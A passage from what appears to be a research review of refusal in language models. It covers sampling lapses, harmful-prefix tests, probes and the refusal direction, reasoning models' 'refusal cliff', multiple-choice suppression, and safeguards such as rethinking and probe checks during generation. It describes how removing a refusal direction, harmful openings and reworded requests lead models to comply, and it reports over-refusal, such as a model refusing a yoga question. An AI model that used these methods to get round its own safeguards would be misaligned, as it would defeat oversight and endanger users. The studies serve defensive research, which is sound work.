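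The lapses also cluster on certain requests. At a temperature of 1.0, about 5.5% of Qwen2.5's samples weren't coherent refusals. If that chance were the same for every request, about 43% of requests would have had at least one such sample among ten. Only 17% had a coherent non-refusal. Garbled samples can't easily explain the gap, because even if they made up half of the 5.5%, the expected share would be about 24%. Some requests must be much more likely than others to get a non-refusal, which an average over all requests doesn't show.

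Models also depart from their usual opening much more often than they fail to refuse. At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those used other listed refusal phrases, and the rest, roughly 21% of all samples, matched none. But only 6.6% of samples on the same public set of requests were not coherent refusals, so most of the answers that matched no listed phrase still refused. An evaluator who counted every unusual opening as a failure to refuse would greatly overstate the failure rate.

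### From a rare lapse to a harmful answer

The risk from sampling depends on two numbers: the chance *a* that an answer leaves the refusal opening and the chance *b* that it then continues harmfully. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* samples is

$$P = 1 - (1 - ab)^n$$

Suppose two models leave the refusal opening equally rarely, in 0.1% of answers, but differ in what they do next:

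| Chance of leaving the refusal opening | Chance of then continuing harmfully | Harmful answers expected in 1,000 samples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.95 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |

It would be hard to tell these models apart with an ordinary test, because both would usually get a perfect score. With one sample for each of 330 harmful requests, the first model would give no harmful answers in 73% of tests and the second in 98%.

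If the lapses cluster, the danger is concentrated in a few requests. When a request has a 1% chance of making the first model depart from the refusal opening, the model is almost certain to give a harmful answer within 1,000 samples. When that chance is 0.001%, the probability of a harmful answer within 1,000 samples is about 1%. The team should therefore sample individual requests many times, especially those that have already produced a lapse.

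Developers can reduce either number. To reduce the first, Howard and colleagues have the software begin each answer with greedy decoding. If the result opens as a refusal, the software returns it to the user. Otherwise, it discards the result and samples normally. This raised the average share of preserved refusals at a temperature of 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests that the model didn't refuse. The method works only where the developer controls the software, and it doesn't help once an answer has started badly.

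A prefix test estimates the second number with far fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. If the model fails to open with a refusal 0.1% of the time, a team would need about 100,000 samples to collect 100 lapses. A prefix test can produce 100 continuations from 100 prepared openings. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those openings match the ones the model would produce itself. To check this, the team can take real lapses from ordinary testing, cut each one off at several depths, let the model continue, and compare how often it stops with how often it stops after the prepared openings.

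## When the model registers harm but does not refuse

A model that complies with a harmful request has to learn to recognise the harm if it missed it, or to connect that signal to a refusal if it registered the harm and complied anyway. Researchers tell these cases apart by looking inside the network.

### Probes and directions

At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on requests labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and fits a simple classifier to them. The usual choice is logistic regression:

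$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

A direction is even simpler to compute. The researcher averages the activations over the harmful requests and subtracts the average over the harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

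Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction involves only the first activation. To score a new request, the researcher measures how closely its activations align with that direction, often using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

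Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method to find what they called the refusal direction. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at each layer and at each template token after the request. They kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on another 64 requests while changing the model little in other ways. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction from the activations largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. For example, adding it made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

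An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that separates harmful from harmless requests, but not that the model uses this information, or even that the information is about harm. If the harmful requests come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, the probe may partly learn to tell the datasets apart. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe that gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training data, but only 0.49 to harmful requests worded differently. That was still well above the 0.21 average for harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

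Adding or removing a direction is a stronger test because it shows an effect on what the model does, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. In the data Arditi and colleagues used, the harmful requests were mostly the same ones the models refused, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both.

### Separating harm from refusal

Because the signals for harm and refusal appear at different tokens, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* computes a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

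Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a different test to tell them apart, one in which the two would lead to opposite replies. They put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

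When the request was harmful, the model normally replied "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should not have made the model call a harmful request harmless. The direction seems instead to make refusal words more likely, whatever they mean in context.

Some adversarially worded requests produced a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, the pattern of a suppressed refusal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal mostly intact. The researchers used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It checks whether a request's activations lie closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. But the harmfulness direction varies more between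 categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so a detector built from a few categories may miss others.

The low similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from different tokens, and activations can differ between tokens for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal. *HARC*, published in July 2026, helps by computing both directions again from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The harm direction is then the difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers to the same requests.

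In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harm directions were similar to each other, and so were the two refusal directions, but the harm directions were almost perpendicular to the refusal directions. Token position therefore can't fully explain the separation between harm and refusal. The separation does depend on the layer, because around layer 12 all four directions were close to a single line. The same structure appeared in five model families.

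The researchers then examined three kinds of disguised request that had drawn harmful answers, measuring the model's harm and refusal signals before each answer began. Requests that gave the model a persona produced a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. Requests disguised as code produced little of either. Requests reworded by an automated method produced a weak harm signal, and the model complied with them despite a strong refusal signal.

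Once the model was writing the harmful answer, both signals were strong for the persona and reworded requests, and moderate for the code requests. The model can evidently register harm in what it is writing after missing it in the request. But the researchers measured each signal at the token where it was strongest for that kind of request, so the result shows that the signals appear at some point in the answer, but not whether they last.

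### How much of the harm signal affects refusal

Even if a model represents harm in some detail, its refusals might depend on only part of that representation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this on OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request in a pair to the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to refuse, then repeated the test for its moral judgements.

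The smallest copied part was a single harm direction, and the largest covered three directions computed from stories and scenarios about right and wrong. As the copied part grew, its effect on moral judgement grew too, but its effect on refusal stayed at about the level of the single harm direction. A model like this could judge an act to be wrong when asked about it and still help someone do it.

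The single harm direction doesn't fully explain refusal either. About three-quarters of the activity that influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions, and the experiment doesn't show what that activity represents. The results also differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals depended on broader moral content, while the Qwen2.5-7B result was inconclusive. Refusals by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b depended on harm but could change with the model's written reasoning.

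OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when these directions formed. The moral directions were in place by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest equivalent in the base model. This fits An and colleagues' earlier finding that base models could probably tell many harmful requests from harmless ones before they learned to refuse.

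### Reopening the assistant's turn

These studies mostly measure harm before the answer or in its first few dozen tokens. Zhang and colleagues, whose prefix tests showed refusals dropping sharply after long harmful openings, also trained probes to detect harm up to 500 tokens into an answer. They compared activations from the last token the model had written with activations from the header, a short group of template tokens that normally opens the assistant's turn. They inserted this header again in the middle of the answer.

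The data came from about 22,000 harmless answers and 11,000 harmful ones. The researchers cut each answer to 500 tokens and recorded activations every 25 tokens, which gave about 660,000 examples. They held out about 60,000 of these for testing. A probe that always predicted "harmless" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

The probes at the re-inserted header correctly classified over 99.5% of the held-out examples in models from several families. Probes on the last written token were less accurate at every layer. In plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, harmful and harmless answers separated more clearly at the header as the answers grew longer, but became harder to tell apart at the last written token. Even a single header token worked much better than an ordinary token such as a line break.

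Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to decide immediately after the header whether to refuse. That would fit the missing-contexts explanation, in which training changes behaviour where the data contain a decision.

But re-inserting the header makes the model process extra tokens, so the activations there don't exist when the model writes normally. High accuracy at the header shows that the model can compute a harm signal from the conversation so far, but not that it was already computing one as it wrote. In one example from Gemma 2, a set of internal features linked to refusal was almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and then spiked at the re-inserted header.

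The harmful answers in the training data came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply, and so did the openings in their prefix tests. A probe could therefore do well on those openings partly by recognising how that model writes.

### Two ways to stop the answer

Zhang and colleagues used the re-inserted header in two safeguards that run at regular intervals while the model writes. The first, which they call rethinking, copies the answer so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. Rethinking needs no training and no access to activations.

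In the second safeguard, the software adds the header to a copy of the answer and runs the model once, and the probe classifies the activations. If the probe classifies them as harmful, the software stops the answer. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because it reuses work the model has already done. A separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer.

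The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, with ranges across four sets of harmful requests. XSTest is the set of harmless requests with alarming words.

| Method | Harmful answers stopped after a 500-token opening | Harmless XSTest requests refused or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |

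The safeguards do not reduce over-refusal, because neither can undo a refusal that the model has already begun. The figures of 6.2% for rethinking and 0.4% for the probe must therefore include only requests that the safeguard itself flagged. Users would still get the model's own refusals, so the total refusal rate would be 14.0% to 14.4% with the probe and 14.0% to 20.2% with rethinking. On seven sets of ordinary questions, rethinking flagged at most 0.6% and the probe at most 1.8%.

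A test with adversarially worded requests is better evidence for the probe, because each model wrote its own harmful answers instead of continuing text from the fine-tuned GPT model. The researchers used four automated methods to reword 50 requests and checked the answers every 25 tokens. These are the average shares of answers that went through without a refusal or a stop:

| Model | No safeguard | Rethinking | Probe |
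|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

Ministral-8B is the clearest case of suppressed refusal. The probe stopped 98% of its answers, but when the model got a new chance to refuse, a method called rethinking, it did so for only 40%. The harm was detectable in its activations but usually had no effect on what it wrote. Rethinking worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B, so the method's value depends on how well a model already refuses. It also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, whose activations outsiders can't see, and kept the refusal rate at 90% or more after openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

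The probe can become less reliable after a developer updates the model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions and kept using the same probe. After 1,000 training steps, it still stopped over 99% of answers that began with 100 harmful tokens. But for one of the four rewording methods, the share of requests that got past it rose from 2% to 50% after 500 steps. A team that relies on a probe should test it again, and probably retrain it, after every round of fine-tuning.

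Both safeguards let some harmful text through before the next check, unless the service holds text back until the check finishes. They also work only if the developer controls the software, since anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch them off.

### Is the signal lost or only unreadable?

In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the harm signal disappears as soon as a compliant answer begins. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and trained a probe to distinguish them using the final layer's activations at the end of each request. The probe was over 98% accurate. When they started every answer with the same short compliant phrase and used the same probe on the tokens that followed, its accuracy dropped to near 50%, or chance level.

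They conclude that the compliant opening overwrites the model's representation of harmful intent. But the probe would also fail if the model still represented the harm in a different way. Here is the two-number example again, with a second position added:

| Position | Average for harmful requests | Average for harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the request | (5, 2) | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
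| After the compliant opening | (3, 6) | (3, 1) | (0, 5) |

A probe trained at the end of the request learns to use the first number. After the opening, the first number is the same for both groups, so the probe does no better than chance. A new probe trained at that position could classify the requests well by using the second number, which now carries the signal.

The choice of layer makes this more likely. The final layer's activations feed directly into the prediction of the next token, and the next tokens may be similar after identical openings, whatever the request was. An earlier layer might have kept the distinction.

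Zhou and colleagues' remedy also suggests that the harm signal isn't completely lost. They used a second probe, trained partly on activations from half-written answers, to guide further training, and the resulting models resisted harmful openings much better. The later activations probably contain something useful, although it could come from the harmful text of the answer rather than from the request.

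A compliant opening can't erase the harm signal at the end of the request, because in these models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Kwon found that adding the signal back early in the answer partly restored refusal in small models. It remains uncertain whether the answer's tokens carry the signal forward.

The evidence on this is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained their last-token probes on activations from within the answers, and those probes still did worse than the ones at the header, so an outdated probe can't be the whole explanation. But each probe had to work at many depths, which may have made it worse at any one of them. *HARC* found a clear harm signal within answers using directions averaged over 32 tokens, so the signal may be spread across many tokens and hard to detect in one.

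A direct test would start the answers to harmful and harmless requests with the same neutral text, so that a probe couldn't rely on the wording of the answer. Researchers would then train a new probe for every position and layer, using some of the requests, and test it on others from a different source. They would do the same at a re-inserted header. The possible results would mean different things:

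| Probe from the end of the request | New probe at this position | New probe at a re-inserted header | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The signal is present in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | Works | This token doesn't carry the signal, but the model can recover it from earlier text |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No signal that a simple probe can read |

Even if the new probe worked, the model might not be using the signal it found when deciding whether to refuse. To find out, the researchers would need to strengthen or weaken the signal and see whether the refusal rate changed. They could also pair harmful requests with harmless answers, and harmless requests with harmful answers, to learn whether the signal reflects the request or the answer.

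The result would affect what training has to do. If the signal is present in another form, training only has to connect it to a refusal. If the signal is missing from the answer's tokens, the model first has to learn to keep it there or recover it from the request.

### Why multiple-choice tests don't measure refusal

Refusal can also disappear without a harmful opening, because a test's answer format doesn't allow it. Suppose an evaluator asks the bakery's assistant how long the lemon cake takes to bake, offers four times labelled A to D, and tells it to reply with only a letter. If the assistant replies "C", it has revealed the secret, but it had no letter for declining.

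In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also made an open-ended version of each question by removing the four options and rewording it where necessary. They sampled ten answers to each open-ended question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and counted refusals by matching refusal phrases. In the multiple-choice version, they counted a refusal if the model's most likely next token wasn't one of the four answer letters.

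Llama refused about 10% of the time in the open-ended version, and Qwen about 1%. In the multiple-choice version, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended samples. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused.

Next, the researchers measured how closely Llama's activations matched a refusal direction that they had computed from a separate dataset. For the questions that Llama usually refused, these were the cosine similarities at layer 11, where the signal was strongest:

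| Request | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, for reference | about 0.34 |
| WMDP questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless requests, for reference | about 0.03 |

The signal was about three times weaker in the multiple-choice version. It was at least ten times weaker when measured from the level for harmless requests instead of from zero, so it had almost disappeared. Harmless multiple-choice questions would be a better baseline, because the format might lower the reading regardless of the subject.

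Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they found the ten attention heads that contributed most to the scores of the four letters and switched them off. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65. The probability of "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's open-ended refusals, rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect.

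This is weak evidence that those heads suppress refusal. A model's token probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the letters' scores makes every other token more likely, including "I". The random heads don't control for this, because switching them off left the letters' probabilities almost unchanged. A better test would check whether "I" became more likely by a larger factor than words that begin ordinary answers, such as "The".

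The heads also can't explain the weak signal in the table, because they are in layers 24 to 31 and can't affect what the model has already computed at layer 11. Something in the question or the instructions must have weakened the signal earlier.

The most likely cause is the instruction to reply with only a letter. When the researchers gave Llama the question and options without this instruction, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 on questions that it usually refused in open-ended form. Adding the instruction reduced this probability to about 0.05 in all three wordings they tried, whether the instruction came from the user or the developer. Telling the model only that this was a multiple-choice question had much less effect.

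The internal results for Qwen3-8B are much weaker. Its similarities to the refusal direction were close to zero in both versions, and the comparison used only 67 refused questions. Switching off its letter-selecting heads didn't bring refusal back. The instruction to reply with a letter affected both models' answers similarly, but the evidence for the proposed explanation comes only from Llama.

These tests are a poor measure of refusal whether or not that explanation is right. A multiple-choice score records how often the model picks the right letter. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70% of the questions, but one refuses every open-ended version and the other refuses none. Both would score about 70%. A low score isn't good evidence of refusal either, because it usually means the model doesn't know the answers. Developers can use these tests to find out what hazardous knowledge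 a model has, but they have to ask open-ended questions and score the full answers to find out whether it will withhold that knowledge.

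## Refusal in models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, between special marker tokens before it answers. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one.

An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or complying at its first token. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens first, and any conclusion it reaches then has to carry over into the answer. The bakery's assistant might reason, "The owner wants this recipe kept secret, so I should decline," and then answer, "Zest two lemons." It might also never conclude that it should decline. If *D* is the event that the reasoning concludes in favour of refusing, then

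$$P(\text{harm}) = P(D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } D)$$

Suppose an assistant is repeatedly asked for a harmful recipe. In 90% of its responses, the reasoning correctly concludes that it should refuse, but a fifth of those responses give the recipe anyway. The other 10% all give it. The harmful-response rate is therefore 28%, and 18 of those 28 percentage points come from answers that contradict the reasoning, so better reasoning wouldn't fix them.

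### A sharp drop at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* that many reasoning models fail in roughly this way. They studied ten open models, five trained with reinforcement learning (including QwQ and Phi-4-Reasoning) and five distilled (including versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters).

Their probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer. For examples of refusal, they used harmful AdvBench requests that the model had declined, which they identified by stock phrases in the first 32 tokens of the response. The examples of non-refusal were harmless requests and ordinary answers from the chat dataset UltraChat. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples.

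They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score. In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models from the same family. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. They conclude that the models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses the intention just before the answer.

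### What the probe may have measured

Every refusal in the probe's training data followed a harmful request, and every non-refusal followed a harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect dangerous topics instead of refusal. Yin and colleagues also tested it on new harmful requests, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. The difference between detecting harm and refusing matters in reasoning models too, because Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm and refusal directions in gpt-oss-20b have a cosine similarity of only 0.16. A high probe score in the middle of the reasoning could mean that the model represents the request as harmful without being inclined to refuse.

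Another reason for doubt is that the probe was trained on the token just before the answer, where the last layer is about to produce either "I'm sorry" or the start of an ordinary reply. Its readings are most trustworthy there, at the bottom of the drop. They are less trustworthy on the plateau, where the last layer is predicting the next word of the reasoning.

In well-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score drops little or not at all and may even rise at the end, so the closing markers don't lower it in every model. But the probe was trained to predict refusal at the final token, so it should give high scores there to models that refuse. The comparison therefore supports the final reading but provides little evidence about the plateau.

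Cutting the reasoning short is a better test because it changes what the model does. When Yin and colleagues stopped the reasoning early and inserted the closing marker, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. The model was evidently able to refuse, and further reasoning made it less likely to. The same marker had a smaller effect after shorter reasoning, so the closing tokens can't be the only cause of the drop, and something in the later reasoning must contribute.

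*HarmThoughts* (2026) also describes failures that develop gradually, as a model drops an initial refusal, justifies complying and breaks the task into steps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings that shorter reasoning can make answers safer and that unsafe reasoning is the main cause of unsafe answers.

A smaller weakness is that the labels come from phrase matching. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, hand-labelled 50 answers from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found that phrase matching caught only 36% of its refusals, though it never mistook compliance for refusal. Yin and colleagues' refusal examples are therefore probably genuine, but the probe may give low scores before refusals that don't open with a stock apology.

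The drop is probably real, but the evidence that it marks the loss of an intention to refuse is much weaker. A better probe would compare cases where a model refused a harmful request with cases where it complied with the same request, so that the probe couldn't distinguish them by topic.

### The attention heads and the repair

Yin and colleagues searched the attention heads for the cause of the drop. They applied the probe separately to each head's contribution to the activations at the drop and found that a small share of the heads pushed strongly against refusal.

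Switching off about 3% of the attention heads, chosen for their negative scores, cut harmful responses to below 10%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 3% is about 31 of 1,024 heads. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers didn't generate answers in that case because removing so many heads can make the text collapse.

The higher refusal score is unsurprising, since the probe had picked the heads. The fall in harmful responses is better evidence that the heads matter. Yin and colleagues warn that the same heads may serve other tasks. They report neither over-refusal nor exam scores for the altered models, so this isn't yet a usable fix.

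They propose choosing safety training data by how far each example's refusal score drops from its highest value during the reasoning to its final value. They fine-tune on the examples with the largest drops. They selected 700 examples from a set of about 40,000, which is about 1.7%, the figure in the abstract. The introduction gives 1.3%, which would be about 520 examples and doesn't match the reported experiment.

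| Training data | Examples | Harmful responses, JailbreakBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Exam score, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Selected by a guard model | about 5,600 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Selected by the drop | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

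The paired figures are for the 8- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models. Training on the 700 examples eliminated most harmful responses and preserved exam scores better, but training on the full set produced safer models in all four comparisons. Only one of the four harmful-response rates was below 5%, the level claimed in the introduction.

The experiment has no comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show that selecting by the drop helped. Small safety sets can work well without this selection, as Kim and Kim's 256 examples did. The better exam scores may also come from less training, because the model was updated 175 times with the 700 examples and about 10,000 times with the full set.

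### Where in the reasoning the outcome forms

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied the written reasoning directly. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, had each model reason about every request five times, and sampled five answers from each piece of reasoning. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the reasoning had no influence, a model's answers to a request would be no more alike when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning.

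| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would occur even if the reasoning made no difference, because five answers tend to vary less than 25. If one of the 25 answers complies by chance, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 but averages only 0.08 within the groups of five. This effect could explain much of the fall for the first three models, but not the fifteenfold fall for gpt-oss-20b.

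Individual requests give clearer evidence that the reasoning can determine the outcome before the answer begins. For one request, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model always complied after two of its five pieces of reasoning and always refused after the other three.

To find out where in the reasoning the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such requests for each of two models, kept progressively more sentences of the reasoning, and had the model write the rest ten times. In the DeepSeek model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. Openings that described someone else asking for help usually led to refusal, while openings that started on the task usually led to compliance, even when the wording was otherwise very similar. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the other DeepSeek model, which had learned from the same teacher model. In gpt-oss-20b,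 the outcome formed more gradually.

The difference may come from training. A distilled model can learn to copy the form of deliberation without using it to decide, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety policies. But the models also differ in size. The researchers also chose requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning, so these patterns may not hold for other requests.

Yin and colleagues studied the same 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found a refusal score that stayed high until the end. If the first sentence often settles the outcome, that score can't simply be tracking the decision. The two results would be consistent if the high score mostly reflects harm the model has detected, even when its text is already moving towards compliance. The two studies used different requests, so running a probe on Yamaguchi and colleagues' requests would be a good way to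 check this explanation.

Research on decisions other than refusal suggests that models have no typical point at which they decide. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reasoning model's decision about whether to intervene became readable only near the end of its reasoning.

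### Whether a single direction still controls refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated Arditi and colleagues' test on their four reasoning models, removing a refusal direction computed from either the tokens at the end of the request or the reasoning. All four models then complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary models. The models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests, so the direction wasn't fully separate from their other abilities.

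Yang and colleagues' experiment helps explain why the intervention is less reliable. They took 100 harmful requests that the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model always refused and pushed its activations away from refusal, while controlling which reasoning it could use:

| Reasoning before the answer | Activations pushed away from refusal while answering | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
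| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten during the push | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten during the push | No | 48% |

The original reasoning made the model less likely to comply under the push, which worked on 70% of requests without reasoning but only 39% with it. Reasoning rewritten during the push led the model to comply in 48% of cases even after the push had ended. A single direction can therefore still control refusal in this model, but it does so partly by changing what the model writes and then reads back. The evidence covers one small distilled model, and Yang and colleagues didn't test which sentences in the reasoning had these effects.

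### Reasoning over a written safety policy

Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall a safety policy and reason about it before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it the relevant policy alongside each request, have it write reasoning and an answer, and keep the outputs that a reward model with access to the policy rates highly.
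3. Remove the policy text and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, to improve the reasoning.

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rules from examples. Here the rules appear in the reasoning, and the supervised loss covers those tokens too. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The four models differed in much more than their safety training.

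Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, made a closer comparison by training small open models on policy-based reasoning written by other models. They then used an automated method to reword harmful requests over several turns. The share of these attempts that succeeded fell from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

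The gains were uneven. When the researchers sampled eight answers per request, many requests that had received an unsafe answer received a safe one more than half the time. Unsafe answers also stayed closer than safe ones to the predictions of the model before this training, as measured by KL divergence. Pathmanathan and Huang interpret this as evidence that the model retains its old behaviour despite the new reasoning. The difference could also arise because safe answers contain more policy language, which the earlier model would rarely have written. Llama Guard 3 judged the results, but it also filtered the training data and supplied the reinforcement learning reward, so the models may have learned some of its errors.

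"Deep" in their title refers to resistance to reworded requests, not the ability to stop partway through an answer. Deliberative alignment gives the model many tokens in which to decide whether to refuse, but all of them come before the answer. Its training examples don't include a harmful answer that the model has to abandon. This may be why gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained this way, did so badly in Zhang and colleagues' prefix tests. The method appears to strengthen the decision made before the answer, but not the model's ability to stop once it has started a harmful one.

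Harmful content can also appear in a model's reasoning. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, scored the reasoning and answers of 15 models separately, on about 41,000 prompts each. They call harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer a "leak", and harmless-looking reasoning followed by a harmful answer an "escape". A leak is a refusal that comes too late to keep the harmful content from anyone who can read the reasoning. Average harm scores were higher for reasoning than for answers in every model, but the largest gap was only 0.028 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the problem is rare but serious leaks. Yang and colleagues point out that companies don't release the reasoning of closed models unaltered, so the visible reasoning may differ from what the model wrote.

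### SafeThinker

Despite its name, the system that Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, built for ordinary chat models writes no reasoning. A classifier attached to the model's last layer estimates the risk of each input and chooses one of three paths:

- If the input looks clearly harmful, the software returns a fixed refusal.
- If it looks clearly safe, a "twin" answers. This is a copy of the model that the researchers fine-tuned on 256 harmful requests, using recovery examples as well as ordinary refusals.
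- If the classifier is unsure, the original model and the twin generate the answer together. At each token, the software compares their predictions. It blends them if they are similar and follows the twin if they diverge.

Fang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with harmful openings of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, and also tried versions of the system with parts removed:

| System | Harmful responses after 10 tokens | After 20 | After 40 |
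|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Twin alone | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
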